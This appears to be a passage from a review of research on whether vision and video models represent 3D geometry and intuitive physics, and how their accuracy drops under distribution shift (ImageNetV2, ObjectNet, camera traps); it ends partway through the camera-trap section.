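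They suggest two reasons. Researchers have to add random noise to the frames to extract features from a generator, and this noise makes the embeddings of the same point differ. Video models may also record local motion, which changes from frame to frame even when the point is the same. El Banani and colleagues' matching results are still useful for finding the same point in two photographs, but we can't use them to rank models by how much three-dimensional information the models hold.

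### Shadows, supports and hidden parts

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) went beyond depth and orientation in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, devising a probe for any relation between two marked regions of a photograph. They averaged the patch embeddings within each region, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear classifier on the differences. They tested, for example, whether the classifier could tell if a shadow belongs to a particular person and if a sheet of paper rests on a table or a chair.

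They fitted the classifier on 400 photographs per question and used 100 others to choose the best layer. The scores below are AUC values in percent, so 50 is chance.

| Question about regions A and B | VQGAN | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are they on the same plane? | 81.3 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 62.0 | 71.8 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
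| Are they made of the same material? | 65.5 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Does B support A? | 84.1 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 89.0 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 78.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 91.8 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 represent planes, support, shadows and depth well, but material and hidden parts less well. The lower scores could mean that the models lack the information or that a linear classifier can't extract it.

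The higher scores are also hard to interpret, because the only baseline is random guessing. A shadow usually touches the object that casts it, and a cup usually appears directly above the table that supports it. A classifier that used only the distance and direction between the two regions in the picture might therefore do well on both questions. For the shadow question, each wrong pair did at least match an object with another object's shadow from the same photograph.

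Zhan and colleagues' depth test, on which OpenCLIP scored almost perfectly, was easier than El Banani and colleagues' test, on which CLIP's transformer did poorly, so the two results may not conflict. Zhan and colleagues asked only which of two regions was farther away, and only when the distances differed by at least a fifth. In a room, the lower region in the picture is often the nearer one, so its position is a clue to the answer. El Banani and colleagues required a distance for every pixel, partly because yes-or-no questions are easier to answer from general knowledge of objects. The models' scores differ much more on the perpendicular-plane question than on depth order, with a gap of 24 points between VQGAN (an image generator trained on ImageNet) and Stable Diffusion.

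### Changing the representation

Probing cannot show whether a model uses depth information, but editing the representation can. Suppose one part of an embedding, a, records depth, another part, b, records colour, and the rest of the model computes its output from b alone. A probe would recover depth perfectly from a, but replacing a with the value for a different depth would not change the output.

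As described earlier, Chen and colleagues made such edits in Stable Diffusion. The generator started from random noise and removed it over 15 steps. Depth information appeared early. By step 5, when the picture still looked like noise, a linear probe could recover the layout of a hotel room, while MiDaS could not recover it from the unfinished picture until step 11. The probe is therefore unlikely to have computed the depth itself from what was visible.

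For the edits, Chen and colleagues shifted the depth map of a generated picture, 512 pixels wide, by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then adjusted the model's internal values during the first three steps of generation until the probe's output matched the shifted map, and let the model finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. Across 1,855 edits, the depth of the new pictures moved towards the shifted map. In a similar test on the outline of the main object, the overlap between the intended outline and the new one was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for pictures without the edit.

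These results show that the edited values influence the picture, but they don't quite isolate depth. Shifting a depth map also shifts the objects in it, so a model that represented only the objects' positions in the image might pass the same test. A better test would change an object's distance without changing its position in the image. Chen and colleagues tried something close to this by inserting a second object into the depth map and moving it farther away in steps. In the pictures they show, the new object recedes, sometimes with more blur. But they made these edits by hand and did not measure the results. They also shrank the object in the map as they moved it away, so its smaller size in the picture is not independent evidence that the model applies perspective.

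There is much less evidence of this kind than from readouts. El Banani, Zhan, Huang and their co-authors all read information out without editing anything. Chen and colleagues tested only an early version of Stable Diffusion. They mention one parallel study, which found a non-linear form of depth in another generator. That study used it to make pictures more consistent, but could not steer them towards a chosen depth map. For an encoder such as DINOv2, a comparable experiment would alter the depth information in the embedding of a cup and check whether a robot using that embedding reached to a different distance.

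### Perspective and shadows in generated images

If a generator represents a scene and uses that representation, its pictures should also obey the geometry of photographs. One rule concerns parallel lines. A point on a straight line has coordinates (X + tA, Y + tB, Z + tC), where (A, B, C) is the line's direction and t increases along it. A simple camera places this point at

x = f (X + tA) / (Z + tC), y = f (Y + tB) / (Z + tC)

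As t grows, x approaches fA/C and y approaches fB/C. These limits don't depend on the starting point (X, Y, Z), so all lines with the same direction converge on one vanishing point, provided they lead away from the camera. The edges of a straight street must therefore converge, whatever the buildings look like. Similarly, if a scene has a single lamp, lines drawn from points on a shadow through the points that cast them must all meet at the lamp's position in the image.

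Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for violations of projective geometry in pictures that four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky v3, made from captions of real photographs. To exclude images identifiable from fine pixel patterns, they first trained a ResNet-50 to tell real pictures from generated ones, then kept for the main test only the pictures it was unsure about or misclassified.

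They then trained three classifiers that never received the pixels. One received estimates of how each part of the picture was oriented towards the horizon and the vanishing points, another received only line segments, and the third received only the outlines of objects and their shadows. All three could tell real from generated pictures, with AUC values between 0.72 and 0.97 depending on the classifier and type of scene.

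Sarkar and colleagues conclude that these generators could not reliably reproduce projective geometry. Their examples contain inconsistent shadows and vanishing points, but the classifier scores are weaker evidence of errors because the task resembles the game of guessing which dataset a picture came from. Many of the real outdoor scenes came from driving datasets, where the camera usually looks straight down the road. A classifier might therefore label a generated street as fake because of an unusual camera angle, even if its geometry is consistent. The researchers partly addressed this by also testing on recent photographs from social media and other online sources, where the classifiers still worked.

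Perspective errors are compatible with Chen and colleagues' evidence that a generator uses depth. Their best depth readout worked on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each covering 32 by 32 image pixels. That resolution is enough to place a house behind a tree, but making the parallel edges of ten houses converge on one vanishing point takes far more precision. Stable Diffusion's high score on Zhan and colleagues' shadow question shows that its features help to pair a visible shadow with its object, but drawing a new shadow requires working out where it should fall.

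There is less evidence on newer generators. *ControlVP* (2025), which presents a method for correcting vanishing points, found faulty pictures of buildings from FLUX.1-dev as well as from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and PixArt-α. The paper selected pictures for their errors, so its collection shows that the problem persisted but not how often it occurs.

*Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests whether image models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, arrange objects as requested, not whether they draw perspective and shadows correctly. GPT-Image-2 scored 84.3% on spatial relations described from the camera's viewpoint, up from 78.6% for its predecessor, GPT-Image-1. On relations described in another frame of reference, which the model must convert to the camera's viewpoint, it scored 48.9%, up from 39.4%. Neither study measures how often GPT-Image-2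 misplaces a shadow or a vanishing point, and the results from 2023 are too old to show this.

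## Testing video models for physical expectations

A single picture can break the rules of perspective, and a video can also break rules about how objects behave over time, for example by showing a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Some video models contain a good deal of information about depth, but a model could represent the distance of every visible surface and still have no expectation about the hidden ball.

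### From infants' gaze to a prediction error

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists study their physical expectations with a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, the psychologists infer that it violated an expectation.

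For a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a self-supervised video model from Meta:

1. An encoder f turns the first C frames of a short window into embeddings.
2. A predictor p uses them to predict the embeddings of the next M frames.
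3. A second encoder g, whose weights are a slow-moving average of f's, computes the embeddings of the frames that really followed.
4. The surprise is the distance between the two, which adds up the absolute differences:

surprise = ‖ p(f(first C frames)) − g(next M frames) ‖₁

The window then moves along the clip, and the researchers average the surprise over all positions. The model is correct on a pair of clips if the impossible one has the higher average, so guessing would be correct on 50% of pairs.

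The test needs pairs because the effect is small. In one set of clips, making an object vanish or appear raised the average surprise by only 0.008, from a base of about 0.56. The standard deviation among the possible clips was about twice that, 0.016, so a busy possible clip can have a higher surprise than a calm impossible one. The two clips in a pair are the same in almost everything except the impossible event, so comparing them removes most of this variation.

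### What V-JEPA can predict

V-JEPA learns by predicting the embeddings of large hidden blocks of a video clip from the rest of the clip. The main version was trained on three collections: about 650,000 ten-second clips of human activities, about 200,000 shorter clips of simple actions such as throwing something, and HowTo100M, a set of 1.2 million tutorial videos totaling about 15 years.

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. It got 98% of the pairs right on IntPhys, which shows simple simulated objects; 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more concepts; and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real video. To measure performance on each concept, they trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on HowTo100M alone and compared them with 20 untrained networks.

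| Concept | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects follow a continuous path | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
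| Objects fall if nothing supports them (support) | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects fall if nothing supports them (gravity) | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change their motion spontaneously | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The right baseline is not always 50%. An untrained network got 58% on support, so something other than physics must distinguish some of those pairs.

V-JEPA did not significantly beat the untrained networks on colour, collisions, or solidity (whether objects can pass through each other), or on gravity in InfLevel-lab. The gravity and solidity pairs in InfLevel-lab require a viewer to remember an earlier scene that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so its gravity result there is weak evidence about its grasp of physics, and its failure on collisions is a more serious gap.

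The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the best result for each concept. They did this for every model, and using one fixed number lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

### Predicting embeddings or pixels

VideoMAEv2 also learns by filling gaps, but it predicts pixels instead of embeddings. It scored only slightly better than untrained networks. One possible reason is that most of a pixel predictor's error comes from detail nobody could predict, such as moving leaves. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel frame, so its disappearance barely changes the total error. A model that predicts embeddings can learn to leave out unpredictable detail.

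Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation is the key to V-JEPA's success. Their evidence supports this only partly, because VideoMAEv2, which they compare with V-JEPA, also had different training data. They did show that the way of hiding parts of the clip has little effect on IntPhys scores. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered those scores by about five points, but lowered action recognition scores by about 20.

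The choice of training videos mattered more. V-JEPA performed almost at chance after training only on the clips of simple actions, and best after training on the tutorials. Training on a random 0.1% of the tutorials, 128 hours in total, was enough for it to score above 70% on every IntPhys concept. Garrido and colleagues describe this as a week of video and take it as evidence against the view that a learner needs innate knowledge of objects. But the model went through the same 128 hours until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it saw each hour about 2,000 times.

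### Flipped and reversed clips

An impossible event usually looks unusual in other ways too. When an object teleports, for example, a patch of the image jumps in a way that almost never happens in ordinary video. A model could predict the jump poorly even if it doesn't represent any objects.

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by mirroring clips from GRASP and IntPhys, turning them upside down or playing them backwards. They argue that all three changes preserve the statistics of motion. A mirrored clip is still physically possible, but an upside-down or reversed clip is not if it involves gravity or momentum.

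On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirrored ones, as it should if the model expects things to fall. On IntPhys, it rose only for mirrored clips. The IntPhys result is hard to reconcile with an understanding of physics, and it is also odd because Garrido and colleagues' training procedure included randomly mirrored clips.

These results come from a conference abstract on unfinished work, which gives no figures. Neither result is fully conclusive. An upside-down room looks unusual even in a still image, so the higher surprise on GRASP might have nothing to do with falling. A ball that rolls steadily across a level floor looks just as possible in reverse, so low surprise would be correct for some IntPhys clips. Still, a model that had learned about objects and gravity should have behaved the same way on both tests.

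### A harder test of the same concepts

Some of the V-JEPA researchers then helped build a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 clips made in a video-game engine, with realistic lighting, longer periods in which objects are hidden and, in many clips, a moving camera. The clips come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in it, and either changes course or goes straight. It should change course when the brick is there and go straight when it isn't. A model that merely finds one kind of movement easier to predict therefore gets half the answers right, which is no better than chance.

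| | Old IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People (majority of three) | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

These scores date from mid-2025. For most models, Bordes and colleagues reported the best main-set result from about a dozen runs with different settings, and the held-out set has only 344 clips, so luck alone could easily produce 53 or 54%. Gemini, a vision-language model, answered in words whether a clip was plausible.

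V-JEPA had outperformed people on the old IntPhys. Its largest version got fewer than 0.3% of pairs wrong on each concept in the private test set, while people recruited online got between 12.5% and 30% wrong. If a model had learned that objects persist, its accuracy should not fall to near chance when the scenes become more realistic.

Limited memory might explain part of the drop in performance. If a ball stays hidden for longer than the model's window, the model has no information about it, even if it has learned how balls behave. Clutter is a less likely explanation, because V-JEPA 2 scored 54.0% in the simplest scenes and 59.4% in the most complex ones. The simple subset is small, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that simpler scenes helped.

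### Video from three children's head cameras

Infants need far less visual input than these models to learn that objects persist, so perhaps the models are trained on the wrong kind of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a set of 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months, and compared it with three other models on IntPhys 2.

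| Model | Training video | Hours | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 472 | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection | 1.73 million | 52% |

Su and colleagues say the SAYCam data is 0.01% the size of V-JEPA 2's, but by their own figures it is about 0.03%. The small model matched the much larger one only because neither did much better than guessing.

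The table gives reason to doubt that more video or more natural video is enough. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 3,700 times as much video as the SAYCam model and scored only two points higher. The SAYCam model was trained on video close to what a child sees, but it scored no better than the model trained on tutorials.

Volume and naturalness may still matter, because a test on which every model scores near chance can't distinguish which is closer to learning the concept. V-JEPA 2 also scored 57.5% in Bordes and colleagues' study and 52% in this one, a larger gap than between any two models in the table. The kind of video did matter on the old IntPhys, where models trained on tutorials did far better than those trained on short clips of actions.

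SAYCam is also a small sample of childhood. A child who is awake 12 hours a day sees 472 hours in about 40 days. Su and colleagues acknowledge that more video of this kind might help.

### Asking about forces

Vision-language models can also answer direct questions about physics. *NewtPhys*, published in June 2026, placed simulated objects in reconstructions of real scenes, so the exact forces and collisions were known. It generated 141,000 multiple-choice questions from these scenes, tested 56 vision-language models, and separately fitted small readouts to ten encoders.

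Guessing among four options gives 25%. The largest open model of each family averaged 27.2% on questions that required remembering an object that had gone out of view, which agrees with the poor results on IntPhys 2. The best open models reached about 45%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, the two closed models in the study, did best overall but had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of the open models. Models were much better at naming a material (42.6% on average) than at estimating its properties, such as density or stiffness (24–34%).

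As in the tests that withheld the image, some correct answers came from general knowledge. When the researchers covered the object a question was about, 12 of 31 models became more accurate.

*NewtPhys* is a demanding test, and low scores on it can have different causes. People would be surprised if a toy fell through a table, but few could estimate its stiffness in physical units from a video. The study includes no human scores, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the units.

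### Filming experiments and asking models to continue them

Video generators allow another kind of test because they have to produce the next few seconds themselves. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with liquids, mirrors, magnets, heat and falling dominoes. They filmed each experiment twice, using fixed cameras at three angles. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a model either up to three seconds of a recording or only the last frame of that segment, then compares the model's continuation with the five seconds that followed.

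The experiments include arrangements that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, and the recording stops just before the first domino touches the second. The dominoes beyond the duck should stay upright.

The score depends mainly on where things move. A program marks every pixel that changes in each clip and divides the area marked in both clips by the area marked in either. If movement covers 1,000 pixels in each clip and 400 of these coincide, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25. Two other measures of overlap add the timing and the amount of movement. Because no two takes of a real experiment are identical (their overlap in location is only 0.68), the score divides each overlap by the value for the two real takes:

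score = average of (overlap of model and reality / overlap of two real takes) − extra pixel error

A second real take would therefore score 100%. To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick the generated one. Accuracy near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, means that Gemini could not reliably tell the generated clips from the real ones.

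| Model (scores from January 2025) | Gemini identified the generated clip | Physics-IQ score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8% |
| VideoPoet, several frames | 77.3% | 29.5% |
| Lumiere, one frame | 79.8% | 19.0% |
| Pika 1.0 | 80.5% | 13.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 81.3% | 14.8% |
| VideoPoet, one frame | 85.4% | 20.3% |
| Lumiere, several frames | 86.9% | 23.0% |

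Sora's clips looked the most realistic but scored the worst on physical understanding. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. When asked to continue a clip of a burning match going into water, for example, Runway Gen 3 produced a realistic candle that appeared from nowhere and lit up. Each frame looks like a photograph, and a generator can learn to produce such frames without keeping track of which objects exist.

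The statistics are less convincing. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score is −0.46, which could easily be chance, and without Sora it becomes +0.21. Sora also lost points because it often cut to another camera angle when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which is unrelated to physics. It is safe to conclude only that a realistic video can still show incorrect physics.

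The physics score agrees fairly well with people's judgement. In three of four comparisons between models, most people found the higher-scoring model's clips more plausible. When they compared generated clips with real ones, they chose the real clip in at least 23 of 25 cases for every model.

A later audit found that some of the errors came from the benchmark itself. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) judged 34.8% of the prompts unclear or wrong. In 29.8% of the videos, they found movement unrelated to the experiment that either came from the apparatus or could not have been predicted by any model. They corrected both problems and changed how the score is calculated. Among six newer generators, four of the 15 pairs changed order. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, partly because removing the irrelevant movement lowered its score more than the others'. Sora 2 rose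 from last to fifth, helped by prompts that made it keep the camera still.

### Scores for the generators of 2026

Comparing a generated clip with one recording has a further weakness, because more than one continuation may be physically possible. Measuring the motion directly is also difficult. Suppose a generated ball falls 300 pixels in 20 frames. Whether this matches gravity depends on how many metres a pixel represents and how long a frame lasts, and a generated video has no true value for either.

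Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by putting two objects in the same clip. Objects dropped from heights h₁ and h₂ take times t₁ and t₂ to land, and gravity requires

h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

The units cancel, so pixels and frames are enough. Other relations are even simpler. Two blocks of different mass on identical slopes should arrive together, because mass doesn't affect how fast a block slides. For two quantities a and b that should be equal, the score is

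S = 1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

If one block arrives after 40 frames and the other after 50, S is 0.89. The test covers eight phenomena. Each generator starts from a written description and the first frame of a real recording. The table shows the results published in September 2026.

| Generator | Gravity | Sliding blocks | Pendulums | Collisions | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
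| Wan 2.2, 14B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Because their visual scores are so similar, the results show that a generator can make good-looking video with bad physics, but not whether visual and physical quality are related. They therefore don't establish the claim by Thozhiyoor and colleagues that the two are nearly independent.

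The lowest scores probably reflect more than inaccurate motion, so a low average doesn't mean that the generator has learned a slightly wrong law of motion. For collisions, the score is the share of clips in which the right block travels farther, so random outcomes would score about 0.5. With scores between 0 and 0.07, most clips probably went wrong in some more basic way, perhaps because a block never moved. Similarly, a score of 0.08 for sliding blocks could come from timing alone only if one block took about 25 times as long as the other.

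Vision-language models were not much better at spotting violations. They were given real and simulated clips, some of which broke the relevant physical law, and classified each as correct or incorrect. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66%, and the other three models scored between 50% and 55%.

### Laws or similar cases

A video generator's motion can look right on familiar examples because the generator has learned a physical law or because it copies similar training cases. Suppose a ball moving at speed v hits an identical ball at rest, head-on and with no loss of kinetic energy. The first ball stops and the second leaves at speed v. A generator that had learned this law would be right for any v. One that had only stored training cases with speeds from 1 to 4 metres per second could handle a speed of 3.1 by copying the closest case. At 8 metres per second, the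 closest case would be 4, so the second ball would leave at half the correct speed. Adding training cases between 1 and 4 would make the copies more accurate within that range but not outside it.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied generators trained on simulated collisions and found that they handled new cases by imitating similar ones from training. Motamed and colleagues cite this work both for the view that generators reproduce common patterns and as a sign that they could acquire physical laws with enough data. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because with enough varied data, some training case is nearly always close to the test case, and ordinary tests can no longer distinguish copying from applying a law.

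The encoder experiments in *NewtPhys* show the same pattern. The readouts were trained to predict the force of gravity using scenes that all had Earth's gravity. When the researchers varied gravity between a tenth of its normal strength and about twice that strength, the readouts predicted its direction as well as before, but their error in magnitude rose for every encoder. For DINOv2, it rose from 14.8 to 33.8. This is only weak evidence against the encoders, because training with constant gravity didn't require the readouts to use information about how fast things fell, even if the encoders supplied it.

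### Is watching enough?

One argument that models can learn physics from passive watching is that predicting the next frames of a video well requires accounting for how objects move, fall and mix. Motamed and colleagues compare this with language models, which learn grammar from predicting the next word, and with theories that the brain constantly predicts sensory input. The best evidence for this view is V-JEPA's results on vanishing objects and physical support, since nobody programmed any notion of an object into the model.

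Watching can also reveal quantities that nobody can see. If two objects collide and no other force matters, their changes in speed give the ratio of their masses:

m₁/m₂ = |Δv₂| / |Δv₁|

A viewer can learn which object is heavier without pushing anything. Videos also often show what happens when other people act on objects, such as when cooks and carpenters push, drop and cut things.

The case for letting models act is that a viewer doesn't carry out the experiments it watches. Motamed and colleagues describe this as an argument about causes. Video shows a model which events occur together, but never what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Suppose a hand slides a box across a table. The acceleration is a = F/m, so a strong push on a heavy box can look exactly like a gentle push on a light one. Someone who pushes the box can feel the force. People on video also choose their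 actions to suit the situation. If they push heavy boxes hard and light ones gently, all the boxes move alike, and a viewer could conclude that weight doesn't matter.

V-JEPA's failures fit this argument because they include collisions and solidity, where objects affect one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest a system may have to handle objects to learn about such interactions, but they also offer more ordinary explanations, such as a low frame rate and too few collisions in the training videos. Su and colleagues suspect children learn physics by relating what they see to how they move. SAYCam records what the children saw while they acted, but not their actions, so the failure with SAYCam is what we would expect if Su and colleagues are right. We would also expect it if 472 hours of video were too little.

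Even records of actions can separate causes from coincidences only if the actions vary independently of the situation. Robot policies, which learn from actions, can still rely on irrelevant cues.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same video, give only one of them the record of actions, and compare both on IntPhys 2. None of these studies did this. Su and colleagues point to BabyView, a collection of children's head-camera video with accelerometer readings. It would allow part of the comparison, because the readings show how the camera moved but not how hard the child pushed.

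## Accuracy under distribution shift

People who use a vision model often want to know something simpler than whether it expects a hidden ball to reappear. They want to know how often it will be wrong in their own kitchen, warehouse or forest, which differs from the places in the training pictures. Researchers estimate this by testing a trained model on two sets of labelled images: held-out pictures from the same source as the training data, and pictures from somewhere else. The usual measure is

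loss from shift = error on the new data − error on the original test data

A model that mislabels 10% of the held-out pictures and 25% of the new ones has a loss of 15 percentage points.

Three kinds of change can cause such a loss. First, the inputs can change while the correct labels stay the same, as when a café is darker than the kitchens in the training set. Second, the frequency of each class can change. Suppose a model recognises 96% of cups and 80% of bowls. Its accuracy is 88% on equal numbers of each, but 83.2% in a soup kitchen where one object in five is a cup and the rest are bowls, even if no cup or bowl looks any different. Third, the relation between a cue and the label can change. In the earlier example of cups on wood and bowls on white cloth, the classifier that followed the background lost 45 points of accuracy once the background stopped predicting the object.

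A distribution shift directly exposes a shortcut only when it changes the relation between cue and label. Most benchmarks mix this change with other kinds of shift, so a large drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model learned a shortcut.

### A careful copy of ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on a second test set built in the same way as the first, where one might expect almost no loss of accuracy. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Its photographs are new but come from Flickr, ImageNet's main source, and were uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals. Paid online workers picked the pictures that matched each class, following nearly the same instructions as the original workers.

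Every model did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the full range of pictures it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test set. If E is a model's error, then

E(S′) − E(S) = [E(D) − E(S)] + [E(D′) − E(D)] + [E(S′) − E(D′)]

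The first bracket measures overfitting to the test set. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so they might have selected models that happened to suit those pictures. The second bracket measures the real difference between the two sources, and the third measures chance variation from drawing the new sample.

With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point of the drop in accuracy. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with 1.1 points on the new one, which is evidence against overfitting. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, since their designers had the most test results to learn from. Recht and colleagues admit that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they consider a difference between the sources more likely.

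Recht and colleagues found a possible explanation in the workers' choices. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, changing only how they used selection frequency to choose the images.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
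| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the original test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly as much as separated the convolutional networks published after AlexNet.

The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so ImageNetV2 should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why it was harder in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers judged each picture, so the measured frequency was noisy. Suppose 20% of candidate pictures are clear, and workers pick them 90% of the time, while the other 80% are unclear, and workers pick them 60% of the time. Among the pictures that exactly nine of ten workers picked, about 29% are unclear ones that scored high by chance,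 and the true average frequency is 81% rather than 90%. ImageNet's pictures had already been selected for clarity, so far fewer of them scored high by chance. Matching the two sets on the noisy score therefore left ImageNetV2 with less clear pictures than ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers whether each picture matched its label. On average, 85.2% said yes for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy, so most of the drop came from harder pictures. The models still seem partly at fault, because people reportedly classify both sets about equally well. But ImageNetV2 is poor evidence that models had learned ImageNet's peculiarities instead of its objects.

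### Changing the pose, the viewpoint and the room

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to counter the habits of photographers. They asked people to photograph household objects at home. Through a phone app, they told each person which room to use (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), how to turn the object, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The app never showed an example picture, since people might have copied it. The test has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

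On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. People recognised about 95% of the objects in a preliminary test with seven annotators. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their scores on the two datasets did not close.

In 23% of the submissions, participants cheated by photographing a screen instead of a real object. Barbu and colleagues deleted these pictures, partly because models recognized them very easily. The screens presumably showed ordinary web photographs. If so, the models were better at recognizing a picture of a teapot on a monitor than a real teapot lying on its side in a bathroom.

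Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the loss in accuracy to the changes they made in room, rotation and viewpoint. They ranked these conditions by accuracy for each kind of object, then averaged over objects. The gap between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They also report that choosing only the best conditions mostly restores ImageNet-level accuracy.

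This method exaggerates the effects, because one room would score best by chance even if rooms made no difference. There are about 160 pictures of each object, or about 40 per room. With that few pictures and an average accuracy of 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The figure for rooms is therefore almost no evidence that the room affects accuracy. Chance also inflates the other two figures somewhat, though turning a chair upside down very likely does affect accuracy.

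Cropping gives better evidence about the effect of the background. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that models given only the part of the image inside a box around the object did 10–15% better on ObjectNet than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20–30% better than in the paper's own run on whole images. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. A substantial gap remained after cropping, and pose and viewpoint are the obvious candidates to explain it.

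The unfamiliar look of phone pictures doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty either. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes, which is equivalent to fitting a linear probe. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to only 50% with 64. So when a teapot was in an unusual pose, a linear readout could not easily recover its class from the embedding.

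### Animals at a new camera

Biologists fix camera traps to trees or posts, and heat or movement triggers each camera to take a picture. No photographer chooses the moment or the framing. The background at each location barely changes, so a network can easily learn to associate particular animals with particular backgrounds.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of these locations on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine locations that were not in the training data.

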